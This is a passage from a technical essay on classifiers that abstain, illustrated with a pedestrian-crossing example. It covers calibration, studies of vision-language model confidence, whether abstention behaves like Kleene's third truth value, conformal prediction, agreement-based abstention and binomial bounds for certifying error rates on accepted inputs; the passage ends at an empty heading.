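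Calibration still matters to a designer who applies Chow's cut-off directly, but it gives almost no benefit to one who sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled images.

Averaging five networks reduced the gap most, because it changes how the images are ranked. Self-adaptive training, which replaces doubtful labels during training, helped a little. Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small second network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether the classifier would be wrong. If this network beats the confidence score, those features contain information about errors that the score misses. The second network added almost nothing on CIFAR-10, but it clearly beat the softmax score on CIFAR-100 and had a larger advantage on the cars. The ensemble was the only method that left the second network little to improve on all three datasets.

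None of this prevents problems when the test data differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted with noise, blur, fog, snow and other effects at increasing strength, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. The gap grew with the strength of the corruption, and the classifiers gave wrong answers high confidence. A threshold that worked on the clean photographs would then accept many of the errors it was meant to reject.

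### What an abstention signals

Suppose an ensemble of five networks averages 0.5 for "pedestrian" on each of three images. The first shows a man with one foot on the kerb, and every network outputs about 0.5. The second shows a snowy street, and the outputs are 0.95, 0.85, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05. The third clearly shows a pedestrian behind a pram, but all five networks are too small to interpret the pram, and they again output about 0.5.

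The program abstains on all three inputs. The man at the kerb is a borderline case, the snow is unfamiliar, and the model is too weak to classify the pram. The spread of the ensemble's outputs distinguishes the snow from the other two, but it does not distinguish the man from the pram. A larger network would classify the pram, but the man would remain a borderline case. If the ensemble passes only its average to the planner, the planner can't pick out the snow either.

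For abstention to serve as a third truth value, it should at least be common where competent people disagree. There is some evidence about this, mostly indirect. Rabanser and Papernot used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which add fresh labels from human annotators to the two photograph collections, and selected the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the most labelling noise. The noisier the group, the lower the network's accuracy at a given coverage. Networks therefore make more errors on disputed images, which would encourage abstention there if the score reflected the difficulty, but the test does not count how many abstentions fell on those images.

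However, Traub and colleagues examined the most confident errors of two scoring methods on CIFAR-10 and found that the images were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A person might well have hesitated over these images, but the network gave them some of its highest scores. This evidence comes from only a few images, and where the label is wrong, the network's confidence may have been justified.

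Rabanser and Papernot tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a small Google language model, on text-only multiple-choice exam questions, which they sorted by how far people and language models agreed on them. The gap, averaged over all coverages, was 0.107 for the full set, 0.018 for the easiest quarter and 0.316 for the noisiest. Part of this contrast comes from the sorting itself, because Gemma is likely to get a question wrong if language models tend to disagree with people on it.

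Disagreement between annotators is also an imperfect sign of a borderline case. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people spatial questions about real images, such as which object is closer to another. When two people answered the same question, at least one was right 91% of the time, so most of those questions had a right answer that one person could find and another could miss. Before using disagreement to judge abstentions, a researcher would have to separate mistakes from cases where no answer is right, for example by showing annotators each other's reasons and asking again.

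*HumblePRM* (2026) trains Qwen 3.5 2B, a small model that takes images and text as input and produces text, to abstain on ambiguous images. Ordinary reward training scores only the final answer, whereas HumblePRM separately rewards a factual description of the scene and a judgment on whether that description supports a conclusion. After training, the model abstained considerably more often on ambiguous images, and its accuracy on clear ones was roughly the same as with ordinary rewards. The ambiguous images include blocked views, poor captures and objects with an unclear function, so the training does not distinguish between flaws in the image and ambiguity in the scene itself.

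### Models that answer questions about images and video

The two obvious ways to get a confidence score from a vision-language model are to ask it for a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and to read off the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested both on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now several generations old. The 300 multiple-choice questions were about what was in a short video, the order of events, or why something happened. The model was given up to 18 frames from each video and had to choose one of five options and report its confidence.

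Accepting every valid answer gave 98.7% coverage and an error rate of 23.6%. With a threshold of 0.71 on the reported confidence, coverage fell to 63.7% and the error rate to 9.4%. The threshold discarded 105 answers and removed 52 of the 70 errors, so about half of the discarded answers were correct.

The reported confidence took only a few round values, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the resulting curve has steps, although Ortiz describes it as smooth. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 changed coverage by less than a percentage point. At 0.92, coverage dropped to 17.3%, with one error in 52 answers. An operator who wanted 40% coverage would have to choose at random among answers with tied confidence.

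Ortiz then cut the evidence by two thirds, to six frames per video. At the same threshold of 0.71, coverage fell to 53.7% and the selective risk stayed at 9.3%. The average reported confidence fell by only about 3%, from 0.832 to 0.804. Ortiz concludes from this that the model does not "know when it does not know".

That standard is too harsh. Losing two thirds of the frames raised the error rate on all answers by only 3.8 percentage points, from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a well-calibrated confidence should have dropped by about that much. It dropped by 2.8 points. For this change in the evidence, the threshold worked as a designer would want, because the system abstained more often and the error rate among accepted answers stayed steady.

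The probabilities that the model assigned to the options better support Ortiz's worry. Showing frames from only the first half of each video lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of the chosen option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861, so the model's overconfidence grew from about 5 points to about 9. The drop in accuracy is about 15 questions out of 300, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In one video, a brown dog holds a white dog down with its paws. The model chose the right option with a confidence of 1.00 when shown 18 frames, but a wrong one with a confidence of 0.70 when shown six.

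Keeping error low can greatly reduce coverage. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, on 1,440 claims that a given object appears in an image. The paper's confidence score measures how much less likely a claim becomes when the image is replaced with a blank one. A large drop suggests that the claim is based on the image rather than a guess about what such images usually contain. Even with this score, the model could assert only 18% of the claims when false claims were limited to 5%, and 40% when the limit was 20%. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods that need no extra training and concluded that none reaches coverage high enough for deployment.

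The newest models make far fewer errors in the first place. On FlowBench's questions about relative position, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%. On questions that require a cut-off, such as how many objects are near another one, the model was right 85.6% of the time and people 71.3%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

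The remaining errors are still concentrated in perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, developed from ones that at least one recent model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

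The exam does not measure abstention, but its results help show which confidence scores could work. Given four tries, the top five models solved every family of related questions at least once, so many of their failures are intermittent. Asking several times and comparing the answers would reveal some of these failures, but it would take longer.

Other errors persist when the question is repeated. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 perception questions in all three runs, before the test added GPT-6 Astra. Among the counting questions, the share was 62%. Comparing the models' answers would still lead to abstention if their wrong answers differed, but would make a shared wrong answer look certain.

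*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) suggests that the second possibility is common. It sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks, and a little over half were failures of perception, such as missing the detail that decides the answer. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failing models failed for the same cause. Two models can miss the same detail and still answer differently, so they would agree on a wrong answer less often than that. But an ensemble catches an error only when its members disagree, and models that all overlook a pedestrian's foot at the edge of the frame will tend to agree that the crossing is clear.

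## Does abstention behave like a third truth value?

A third truth value needs rules that determine the value of a compound claim, such as "the light is green and the crossing is clear", from the values of its parts. For abstention to serve as the third value, these rules must give correct results when a classifier supplies the values of the parts.

### Kleene's tables

The standard rules for an undecided value come from the logician Stephen Kleene, and logicians call them the strong Kleene tables. Claims take the values true (T), false (F) and undecided (U). "Not" swaps T and F and leaves U as it is. The order of the parts makes no difference to "and" and "or":

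| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T |
| T | U | U | T |
| T | F | F | T |
| U | U | U | U |
| U | F | F | U |
| F | F | F | F |

If we rank the values F < U < T, "and" picks the lower of the two and "or" picks the higher.

The tables make sense if U means "not settled yet". Suppose nobody has checked the crossing, but the light is red. "The light is green and the crossing is clear" is then false, whether or not the crossing is clear. If the light is green instead, the claim could still be true or false, so it gets U. Every entry in the tables can be found by replacing each U with T and F in all possible ways. The entry is T or F if all the results agree, and U otherwise. Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014), in *Borderline vs. unknown*, express this by letting U stand for the set of both ordinary truth values.

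### Where "not settled yet" works

Model checking verifies hardware and software by exploring the states a system can reach and checking a property in them. Often there are far too many states to explore. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (1999), worked out what checking only some of them can establish. They keep the explored states and add one state that represents all the others, in which every basic claim has the value U. They then apply Kleene's rules, treating "in every next state" as a long "and" and "in some next state" as a long "or".

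Suppose a program is checking that a traffic-light controller never gives cars and pedestrians a green light together, and has explored one million of the controller's ten million states. If it has found a reachable state where both lights are green, the property is F, whatever the nine million unexplored states contain. If it has found none, the property is U, because there could be one among the unexplored states.

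Bruns and Godefroid prove that a T or F from the partial model also holds for the complete system. Kleene's rules have a feature that makes this work: replacing a U in the inputs by T or F may turn a U in the output into T or F, but it never changes an output that is already definite. The check is also cheap. In effect it runs an ordinary two-valued check twice, once with every U counted as false and once with every U counted as true. If the property holds even in the pessimistic run, it is T. If it fails even in the optimistic run, it is F. (For this to work, "not" may stand only in front of basic claims.)

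A similar third verdict is useful for a monitor, a program that watches another program while it runs. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the verdict by the ways the run could continue. It is true if every continuation satisfies the property, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. One of their examples is the rule that a program must not start any parallel threads before it has finished initialising. The verdict is inconclusive until one of these events happens. It becomes permanently true if initialisation finishes first, and permanently false if a thread starts first. For some properties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", the verdict stays inconclusive however long the monitor runs, because the latest request might still get its answer and a future one might not.

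In Kleene's scheme, new information can only turn U into T or F, but with a selective classifier it can also turn T into U or even F. If the classifier outputs "clear" with an accurate probability of 0.93, it is wrong in 7 of every 100 such cases, and the next image may well show a pedestrian.

Combining the two can make matters worse, because a monitor never withdraws a verdict, even if the labels it received were wrong. Suppose a monitor checks that no pedestrian steps onto the crossing before the car has passed, and the car's approach takes 300 images. If the classifier wrongly outputs "pedestrian" on 1% of images, independently, the chance of at least one false "pedestrian" is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, and one is enough for the monitor to report a violation. Errors on consecutive images usually come in runs, so the real chance would be lower, but the classifier's error rate is still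 a poor guide to the monitor's.

### Testing the tables with probabilities

To compare abstention with Kleene's U, let a claim be T if its probability is at least 0.9, F if its probability is at most 0.1, and U in between. This is Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question with an abstention penalty of 0.1. The probabilities below are exact, so any failure comes from the threshold, not from bad estimates.

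A classifier gives an object on the road a probability of 0.48 of being a pedestrian, 0.47 of being a cyclist and 0.05 of being something else. No class reaches 0.9, so the classifier abstains. "It is a pedestrian" and "it is a cyclist" are both U, so Kleene's table gives U for "it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". But that claim has a probability of 0.95 and should be T. A car has to give way to either, so this may be the only claim the planner needs.

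If the probabilities were 0.48, 0.12 and 0.40, "pedestrian" and "cyclist" would again both be U, but "pedestrian or cyclist" would have a probability of 0.60 and would also be U. The same two values can thus lead to T in one case and U in the other, so no truth table could get both right. Abstention is therefore not what logicians call truth-functional, because the values of the parts do not fix the value of the whole.

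Accepted claims fail the test too. Suppose "the pedestrian has left the crossing" and "no cyclist is approaching" each have a probability of 0.92 and are independent. Both are T, so Kleene's table gives T for their conjunction. But the conjunction has a probability of $0.92 \times 0.92$, or about 0.85, which is below the threshold, so it should be U. If the two claims were always true or false together, the conjunction's probability would be 0.92 and T would be correct.

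The table compares Kleene's value for "A and B" with the values the threshold can produce, depending on how A and B are related.

| A | B | Kleene's value | Possible values with a 0.9 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | anything | F | F |
| T | T | T | T or U |
| T | U | U | U or F |
| U | U | U | U or F |

The row with F is exact, because "A and B" is never more probable than A. In the rows with a U and no F, Kleene's table sometimes gives U where the probabilities justify F, so the system abstains unnecessarily. The row with two T's has a more serious error, because the table can give T to a claim with up to a 20% chance of being false, although the threshold was meant to limit that chance to 10%. The error can grow as more claims are joined. Twenty independent claims with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of only about 0.82.

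A designer can keep conjunctions reliable by setting a stricter threshold for each claim. If each of $n$ claims has at most a $0.1/n$ chance of being false, their conjunction has at most a 0.1 chance of being false, however the claims are related. The threshold becomes 0.95 for two claims and 0.99 for ten. These stricter thresholds reduce the coverage of each claim.

Even in verification, where T and F are safe, the tables produce some unnecessary U's. "It is a pedestrian or it is not" comes out as U whenever "it is a pedestrian" is U, although no state of the world makes it false. In *Generalized Model Checking* (2000), Bruns and Godefroid point out this flaw in their earlier method and replace that method with the thorough semantics. The new method evaluates the whole property in every complete system that the partial model allows, rather than combining the values of the parts, and gives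 U only if the property holds in some of those systems and fails in others. This takes more computation. When the partial model contains no information, the task amounts to deciding whether any system could satisfy the property.

Bauer and colleagues' monitors already test the whole property against every continuation. They therefore return true from the first step for a property joined by "or" to its own negation, even while the property itself is inconclusive. In verification, Kleene's tables approximate a test over all possibilities with less computation, and they err only towards U. With a probability threshold, they can also err towards T.

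### Is "unknown" a truth value at all?

The computer scientist Didier Dubois traces the trouble to a confusion between truth and knowledge. Dubois (2011) labels a claim T if the available information implies it, F if the information implies its negation, and U if it implies neither. A claim labeled U is still either true or false, but the information does not settle which. *On degrees of truth, partial ignorance and contradiction* draws the general conclusion that ignorance is not an additional truth value and that no truth-functional rules can process it correctly.

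Ciucci and colleagues use the Beatles to separate the two readings of U. Paul is a borderline case of "tall", and nobody knows whether George is single. A three-valued logic can give both claims the same middle value. But measuring Paul's height exactly would not settle whether he is tall, while checking the marriage register would settle whether George is single. At the crossing, the man with one foot on the kerb is a borderline case like Paul, and the woman seen through the rain-smeared lens is an unknown case like George.

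Dubois (2026), in *Incomplete information, three-valued logics and formal concept analysis*, moves the third value out of the list of truth values and into a small logic of knowledge called MEL. In MEL, $\Box p$ means that an agent is certain of $p$, and a claim is unknown when neither $\Box p$ nor $\Box \neg p$ holds. Kleene's "a or b" then translates as

$$\Box a \lor \Box b,$$

which means that the agent is certain of $a$ or certain of $b$. For the object on the road we want

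$$\Box (a \lor b),$$

certainty that it is one or the other. Kleene's logic has no way to write that formula, because it applies certainty only to single claims and their negations. The information about the object rules out "both" and "neither". Once we store it as one U for "pedestrian" and one U for "cyclist", all four combinations look possible again.

MEL handles the pedestrian and the cyclist, but not the two claims at 0.92. In MEL, an agent who is certain of $a$ and certain of $b$ is certain of both together. But two claims can each have a probability above 0.9 while their conjunction does not. So the output of a thresholded classifier is not a truth value on Dubois's account, and it isn't quite knowledge either.

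Kleene's tables do work for some kinds of claim. Ciucci and colleagues restate a result by Jonathan Lawry and Yongchuan Tang that Kleene's rules for "and" and "or" are exact for sentences without negation if the undecided basic claims could all be false together and could also all be true together. "Part of a shoe is past the kerb", "a whole shoe is past the kerb" and "both shoes are past the kerb" can meet this condition. Each claim implies the one before it, and an observer who knows nothing must allow for all three being false and for all three being true. The classes of a classifier can't meet the condition while more than one remains possible. If the object is known to be either a pedestrian or a cyclist, the two claims can't both be false or both be true. Kleene's "or" therefore goes wrong whenever a classifier has narrowed the answer to a few classes without settling on one.

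Nuel Belnap devised a four-valued logic for a computer that receives reports from several sources, adding "neither" and "both" to true and false. Dubois's *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* criticises that logic for confusing truth values with states of information. Wansing and Belnap (2010) replied in *Generalized truth values*, and Dubois (2010) answered in the same issue of the journal with *Author's response to Wansing and Belnap's Generalized truth-values*.

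One defence is to accept the description and keep the logic. *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic* treats the values as "told values", which record the information supplied about a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes how the number of values grows as computers pass these records to one another, reaching 65,536 after a few steps. It is implausible that there are 65,536 ways of being true, so it is more natural to read the values as records of information.

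In *Representing ignorance*, Kubyshkina (2016) challenges Dubois's position in a different way. Logics of knowledge usually define ignorance as the absence of knowledge. Kubyshkina argues that the two notions need not be definable from each other, and offers a truth-functional logic for ignorance on its own.

These replies defend using values for information or ignorance, but they don't remove the difficulty with the object on the road. A source can report "a pedestrian or a cyclist" without reporting which, and a system that stores one value for each basic claim can't record that report, whatever we call the values.

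The case for treating abstention as a truth value weakens further because abstention depends on the penalty assigned to it. When the penalty rose from 1 to 4, the crossing program switched from abstaining to answering "pedestrian" at a probability of 0.5, although neither the street nor the available information had changed.

When errors have unequal losses, two T outputs can contradict each other. Suppose that one program decides whether an object is a pedestrian and another decides whether it is a cyclist, both with losses of 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 4 for an abstention. Each outputs T at any probability above 0.2, so for probabilities of 0.48 and 0.47 both output T. These outputs are sensible as cautious decisions, but Kleene's table then gives T for "it is a pedestrian and a cyclist", which has a probability of zero.

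A third value that describes the scene has to be separate from abstention. Lawry, in *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines*, uses three-valued logic for borderline cases and probability for uncertainty, so a claim has separate probabilities of being clearly true, borderline and clearly false. For the smear, these might be 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, and for the man at the kerb 0.04, 0.92 and 0.04. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would abstain on the smear and confidently classify the man as borderline. It could learn this only from images in which annotators had marked borderline cases.

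### Returning a set of classes

A classifier that has narrowed the object down to a pedestrian or a cyclist could return both names instead of nothing. Researchers have long studied this option as class-selective rejection. In a simple version, leaving out the correct class adds 1 to the loss, and each class in the answer adds $\lambda$. Adding class $k$ lowers the expected loss by its posterior $p_k$ and raises it by $\lambda$, so the best answer contains exactly the classes with $p_k \ge \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the answer for the object is {pedestrian, cyclist}. An answer that contains every class amounts to full abstention.

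Conformal prediction builds such sets without exact posteriors. It needs a calibration set of labelled images kept out of training. For each calibration image, the program computes 1 minus the probability it gave the correct class. With 99 images and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest of these numbers. If that number is 0.60, every future answer includes all classes to which the program gives a probability of at least 0.40. For the object, this again yields {pedestrian, cyclist}. The set contains the correct class at least 90% of the time, provided that future images come from the same source as the calibration images.

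The 90% is an average over all images, so the single-class answers can be correct less often. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, 700 get a single class and 300 get several, and that 100 of the sets omit the correct class. If the larger sets always contain it, 100 of the 700 single-class answers are wrong, or about 14%. Limiting the error on accepted inputs is therefore a different requirement.

The test used in the thorough semantics also applies to a set of classes. A claim is T if it holds for every class in the set, F if it holds for none, and U otherwise. For {pedestrian, cyclist}, "pedestrian or cyclist" is T, "pedestrian" is U, and "pedestrian or not a pedestrian" is T. Dubois also represents incomplete information this way, as a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, exactly one of which is true.

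To judge several claims together, the system needs a set of combinations of their truth values. If two independent claims have probabilities 0.93 and 0.92, then both hold with probability 0.856, only the first with 0.074, only the second with 0.064, and neither with 0.006. The smallest set that reaches 90% is {both, only the first}. The first claim is true throughout this set, so it is T. The second claim and the conjunction are true in only part of it, so they are U. These values are consistent, but the system must abstain on the second claim, which would have passed a 0.9 threshold on its own. The method also becomes unwieldy, since twenty yes-or-no claims have over a million combinations.

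### Answering only where every hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener found a way to abstain that makes verdicts final, as they are in verification. They start from a fixed set of candidate classifiers, called hypotheses, and assume that one of them labels every input correctly. The program discards each hypothesis that gets any training example wrong. For a new input, it outputs a class if all the remaining hypotheses give that class, and otherwise abstains.

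Suppose the only measurement is how far the leading shoe extends past the edge of the kerb, in whole centimetres, and each hypothesis has the form "on the crossing if the distance is at least $t$", with $t$ from 0 to 100. The training data contain a person at 12 cm labelled no and a person at 30 cm labelled yes. The hypotheses with $t$ from 13 to 30 fit both examples. They all answer no up to 12 cm and yes from 30 cm, but they disagree in between, so the program abstains there. If a new example at 20 cm is labelled no, the hypotheses with $t$ from 21 to 30 remain. The program now answers no up to 20 cm, and all its earlier answers stand. More examples can only remove hypotheses, and those that remain still agree wherever all of them agreed before.

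The program never makes an error. The correct hypothesis fits every example, so it is always among those that remain, and any answer they all share must be correct. This is certain for any distribution of inputs, even if future inputs don't resemble the training data, as long as the correct hypothesis still labels them correctly.

No strategy with the same guarantee can have higher coverage. If a program answered yes or no at 25 cm while the hypotheses from 21 to 30 remained, at least one of those hypotheses would give the opposite answer and might be correct. The best selection function here is therefore not a threshold on a confidence score.

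El-Yaniv and Wiener also bound how often the program abstains. With $N$ hypotheses and $m$ training examples drawn from the same distribution as future inputs, the coverage satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\phi(f,g) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(N \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For the 101 hypotheses about the kerb, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the program accepts at least 92.5% of inputs. But the bound on the share it rejects grows linearly with the number of hypotheses, $N$, whereas the corresponding bound for ordinary learning grows only with the logarithm of $N$. A rule with 20 on-off settings has 1,048,576 variants, and the bound guarantees nothing until there are about 727,000 examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some problems this dependence on $N$ is unavoidable, up to constant factors.

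With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can be zero, as they show for straight lines that separate points on two arcs in a plane. However many examples the program has seen, the region where all remaining lines agree contains almost none of either arc, so a new point falls inside it with probability zero. But when the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, guaranteed coverage rises with the number of examples. For straight lines, the program can easily test whether to abstain. It adds the new point to the training data, first labeled yes and then labeled no, and abstains if a line can separate the data both times.

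The guarantee depends on perfect labels and on a collection that contains the correct hypothesis. Suppose the correct cut-off is 25 cm and an annotator mistakenly labels a person at 27 cm as no. Together with the example at 30 cm, this leaves only the hypotheses from 28 to 30 cm. These all agree on no at 25, 26 and 27 cm, so the program gives that wrong answer instead of abstaining. If two identical images carry different labels, no hypothesis fits both and the strategy cannot be used. Both problems are common in camera images. Agreement among five networks does not provide the guarantee either, because they are only a small sample of the networks that would fit the training data.

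Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption of perfect labels. Their strategy can match the best hypothesis in the collection on the accepted inputs, so it makes the same errors as that hypothesis on those inputs. The strategy requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest training errors. This is often too hard to compute, so they approximate it.

Agreement among hypotheses closely resembles supervaluationism, the philosopher Kit Fine's account of vague language. On this account, a vague phrase such as "on the crossing" can be made precise in many acceptable ways. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and borderline otherwise. If every cut-off from 13 to 30 cm is acceptable, "a person at 15 cm is on the crossing" and "a person at 20 cm is on the crossing" are both borderline. But "if a person at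 15 cm is on the crossing, so is a person at 20 cm" is true because it holds for every cut-off, whereas Kleene's tables give it U.

Ciucci and colleagues show that supervaluation and Dubois's sets of possibilities have identical mathematics, but the two differ in what the set contains. For El-Yaniv and Wiener, one cut-off is correct and the program has not yet found it. A supervaluationist holds that no cut-off is correct, so further labels could not single one out. Annotators will still label people at 20 cm if asked for a yes or a no. As long as those labels follow some single cut-off, the coverage bound ensures that abstentions become rarer as examples accumulate, so the program will eventually return a firm yes or no for the man at the kerb.

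## Can low error on accepted inputs be checked?

A limit on errors among accepted images can be checked by counting, provided that the requirement says where the images come from and how much confidence the check must give. In full, it reads: for inputs from a stated distribution $P$, the selective risk is at most $r$ and the coverage is at least $k$, shown with confidence $1-\delta$. The confidence clause limits how often the test may pass a bad program. If $S$ is a random sample of test images from $P$, then

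$$\Pr_S[\text{the test passes } (f,g)] \le \delta \quad \text{whenever } R(f,g) > r \text{ or } \phi(f,g) < k.$$

For the crossing program, $r$ could be 1%, $k$ 80% and $\delta$ 5%.

### What each part is for

Without the coverage floor, a program can meet the requirement by abstaining on everything. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in programs that sort alerts about network attacks. The programs have a cap on the share of all alerts they label wrongly. That share is coverage multiplied by selective risk, so a program that accepts 4% of alerts and gets every one wrong still meets a 5% cap.

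One of Li's real configurations comes uncomfortably close to this. With a cap of 5%, the language model Gemma 2 labelled 3.6% of the alerts in one collection wrongly and 6.3% correctly, and it abstained on the rest. It met the cap, although about 36% of its answers were wrong. (Li also saw a different classifier meet its cap by abstaining on every alert, but the result did not recur in 20 retrainings.)

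Requiring a minimum coverage removes the loophole. If wrong answers make up at most 5% of all inputs and coverage is at least 80%, then the selective risk is at most 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%, and the program answers at least 75% of inputs correctly. To guarantee a selective risk of at most 1% with the same minimum coverage, wrong answers could make up at most 0.8% of all inputs.

Selective risk is an average over accepted inputs, so it depends on their distribution. The earlier program, which errs on 1% of daylight images and 6% of dusk images, meets a 2% cap in daylight but exceeds it when 40% of its accepted images show dusk. The stated distribution may also no longer describe the road a year later.

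The confidence level is there because a test set is finite, and a bad program can get lucky on a small one.

Safety guidance for aircraft and cars does not appear to require a joint limit on selective risk and coverage. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, asks applicants in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to define the operating conditions and give quantified bounds on how well a model generalises. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, leaves manufacturers to set and justify their own requirements. A manufacturer could propose a joint limit under either document.

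### Counting errors

Suppose the threshold is already fixed and the test images are independent draws from $P$. The program accepts $n$ of them and gets $e$ wrong. If its true selective risk is $b$, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $b$. The upper limit on the selective risk is the value of $b$ for which a result this good or better would have a probability of only $\delta$:

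$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

With five errors in 1,000 accepted images and $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound on selective risk is about 1.05%. A program with a higher selective risk would make five or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. The observed rate of 0.5% is therefore not quite enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1%.

With no errors, the sum reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$, which can be solved by hand. For 3,000 accepted images, $b$ is about 0.1%.

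The crossing program made 8 errors on 800 accepted images, an observed rate of 1%. Its upper limit is about 1.8%, so it fails a 1% cap. To pass with 800 accepted images, it could make at most three errors. Even a program with a true selective risk of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would make four errors on average and pass only about 43% of the time. It would need roughly 2,600 accepted images for a 90% chance of passing.

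The coverage floor needs a similar calculation, but with a lower limit instead of an upper one. The program accepted 800 of 1,000 images, so the 95% lower limit on its coverage is about 77.8%, which is below a floor of 80%. Coverage depends only on whether the program answers, so this part of the test needs no labels. Li uses a simple bound that subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$ from the observed coverage on $m$ unlabelled inputs. If the program accepted 80.5% of 100,000 unlabelled images, its coverage would be at least 80.1% with 95% confidence.

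The cap and the floor can each be tested at the full 5% level because a program must pass both tests. A program that breaks the cap therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing overall, whatever happens with the floor.

Only the accepted images count towards $n$, which makes strict thresholds hard to check. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives this as a reason to evaluate systems at moderate coverage. It uses a cruder formula, Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that the observed selective risk is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Showing that selective risk is below 1% when there are no errors takes about 18,400 accepted images with this formula, compared with 299 using the binomial equation.

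### What very small targets cost

Even if the labels reveal no errors, showing that the error rate on accepted inputs is below a target $r$ takes about $3/r$ labels at 95% confidence and about $6.9/r$ at 99.9%. The last column below assumes, generously, that a person can label an image in ten seconds.

| Target selective risk | Accepted images, 95% confidence | Accepted images, 99.9% confidence | Labelling time at 95% |
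|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 700 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,900 | 8 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 69,000 | 83 hours |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 6.9 million | 8,300 hours |

The images must also be independent. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds, but they show much the same street. If the program classifies one of them correctly, it will probably classify its neighbours correctly too, so they provide far less evidence than 3,000 separate scenes. Gathering a few million independent scenes could well cost more than labelling them.

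The labels contain errors. If annotators mislabel one image in 1,000, a perfect program will appear to make about three errors in 3,000 images, which pushes the upper limit on its error rate to about 0.26%. Rechecking the apparent errors can correct labels only where the annotator and the program disagree. An image on which they make the same mistake, perhaps because neither saw the child behind the parked van, still counts as correct. When the target error rate is far below the annotators' own, these shared mistakes could easily outnumber the errors the test detects.

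### Choosing the threshold on the same data

The binomial calculation assumes that the threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the labels. In practice an engineer tries several thresholds on the calibration set and keeps the passing one with the highest coverage. Suppose the engineer tries 20 thresholds, all with true error rates above the cap. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64%. They are not independent, since a loose threshold accepts every image that a strict one accepts, but the chance can still exceed 5%.

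The simplest remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, so that each of the 20 gets 0.25%. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search. Their algorithm takes the following steps:

1. Sort the $m$ calibration images by confidence score and use the score of the middle image as the first threshold.
2. Count the errors on the images that this threshold accepts, and solve the binomial equation with $\delta/\log_2 m$ (with the logarithm rounded up) in place of $\delta$.
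3. If the resulting limit is below the target, try a looser threshold halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a stricter one.
4. After $\log_2 m$ steps, return the last threshold along with its limit.

With 25,000 calibration images, the search takes 15 steps. The guarantee applies to the error limit that the algorithm returns. That limit may be above the target if the confidence score ranks the images badly, so a buyer has to check it as well.

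The best-known result is for the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence, and counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five. On images not used in the search, the classifier accepted 59.35% and got 1.89% of those wrong. When the network's first choice had to be correct, the classifier accepted only 25.85% of images at the same 2% target.

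The published counts support a somewhat weaker guarantee than the one reported. The threshold chosen in the search accepted 59.38% of about 25,000 ImageNet images, and 1.81% of the accepted images were misclassified, or about 269 errors in 14,800. With the failure probability of 0.001 divided among 15 steps, the binomial equation gives an upper limit of about 2.3%, whereas the paper's table gives 2.00%. For CIFAR-10, 31 errors in about 3,900 accepted images give a limit of roughly 1.5%, against a published 0.99%. The method does not cause these discrepancies, and the correction is small for ImageNet. Interpolating between the published rows suggests that a 2% limit at this confidence was achievable with about 56% coverage.

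### What later methods guarantee

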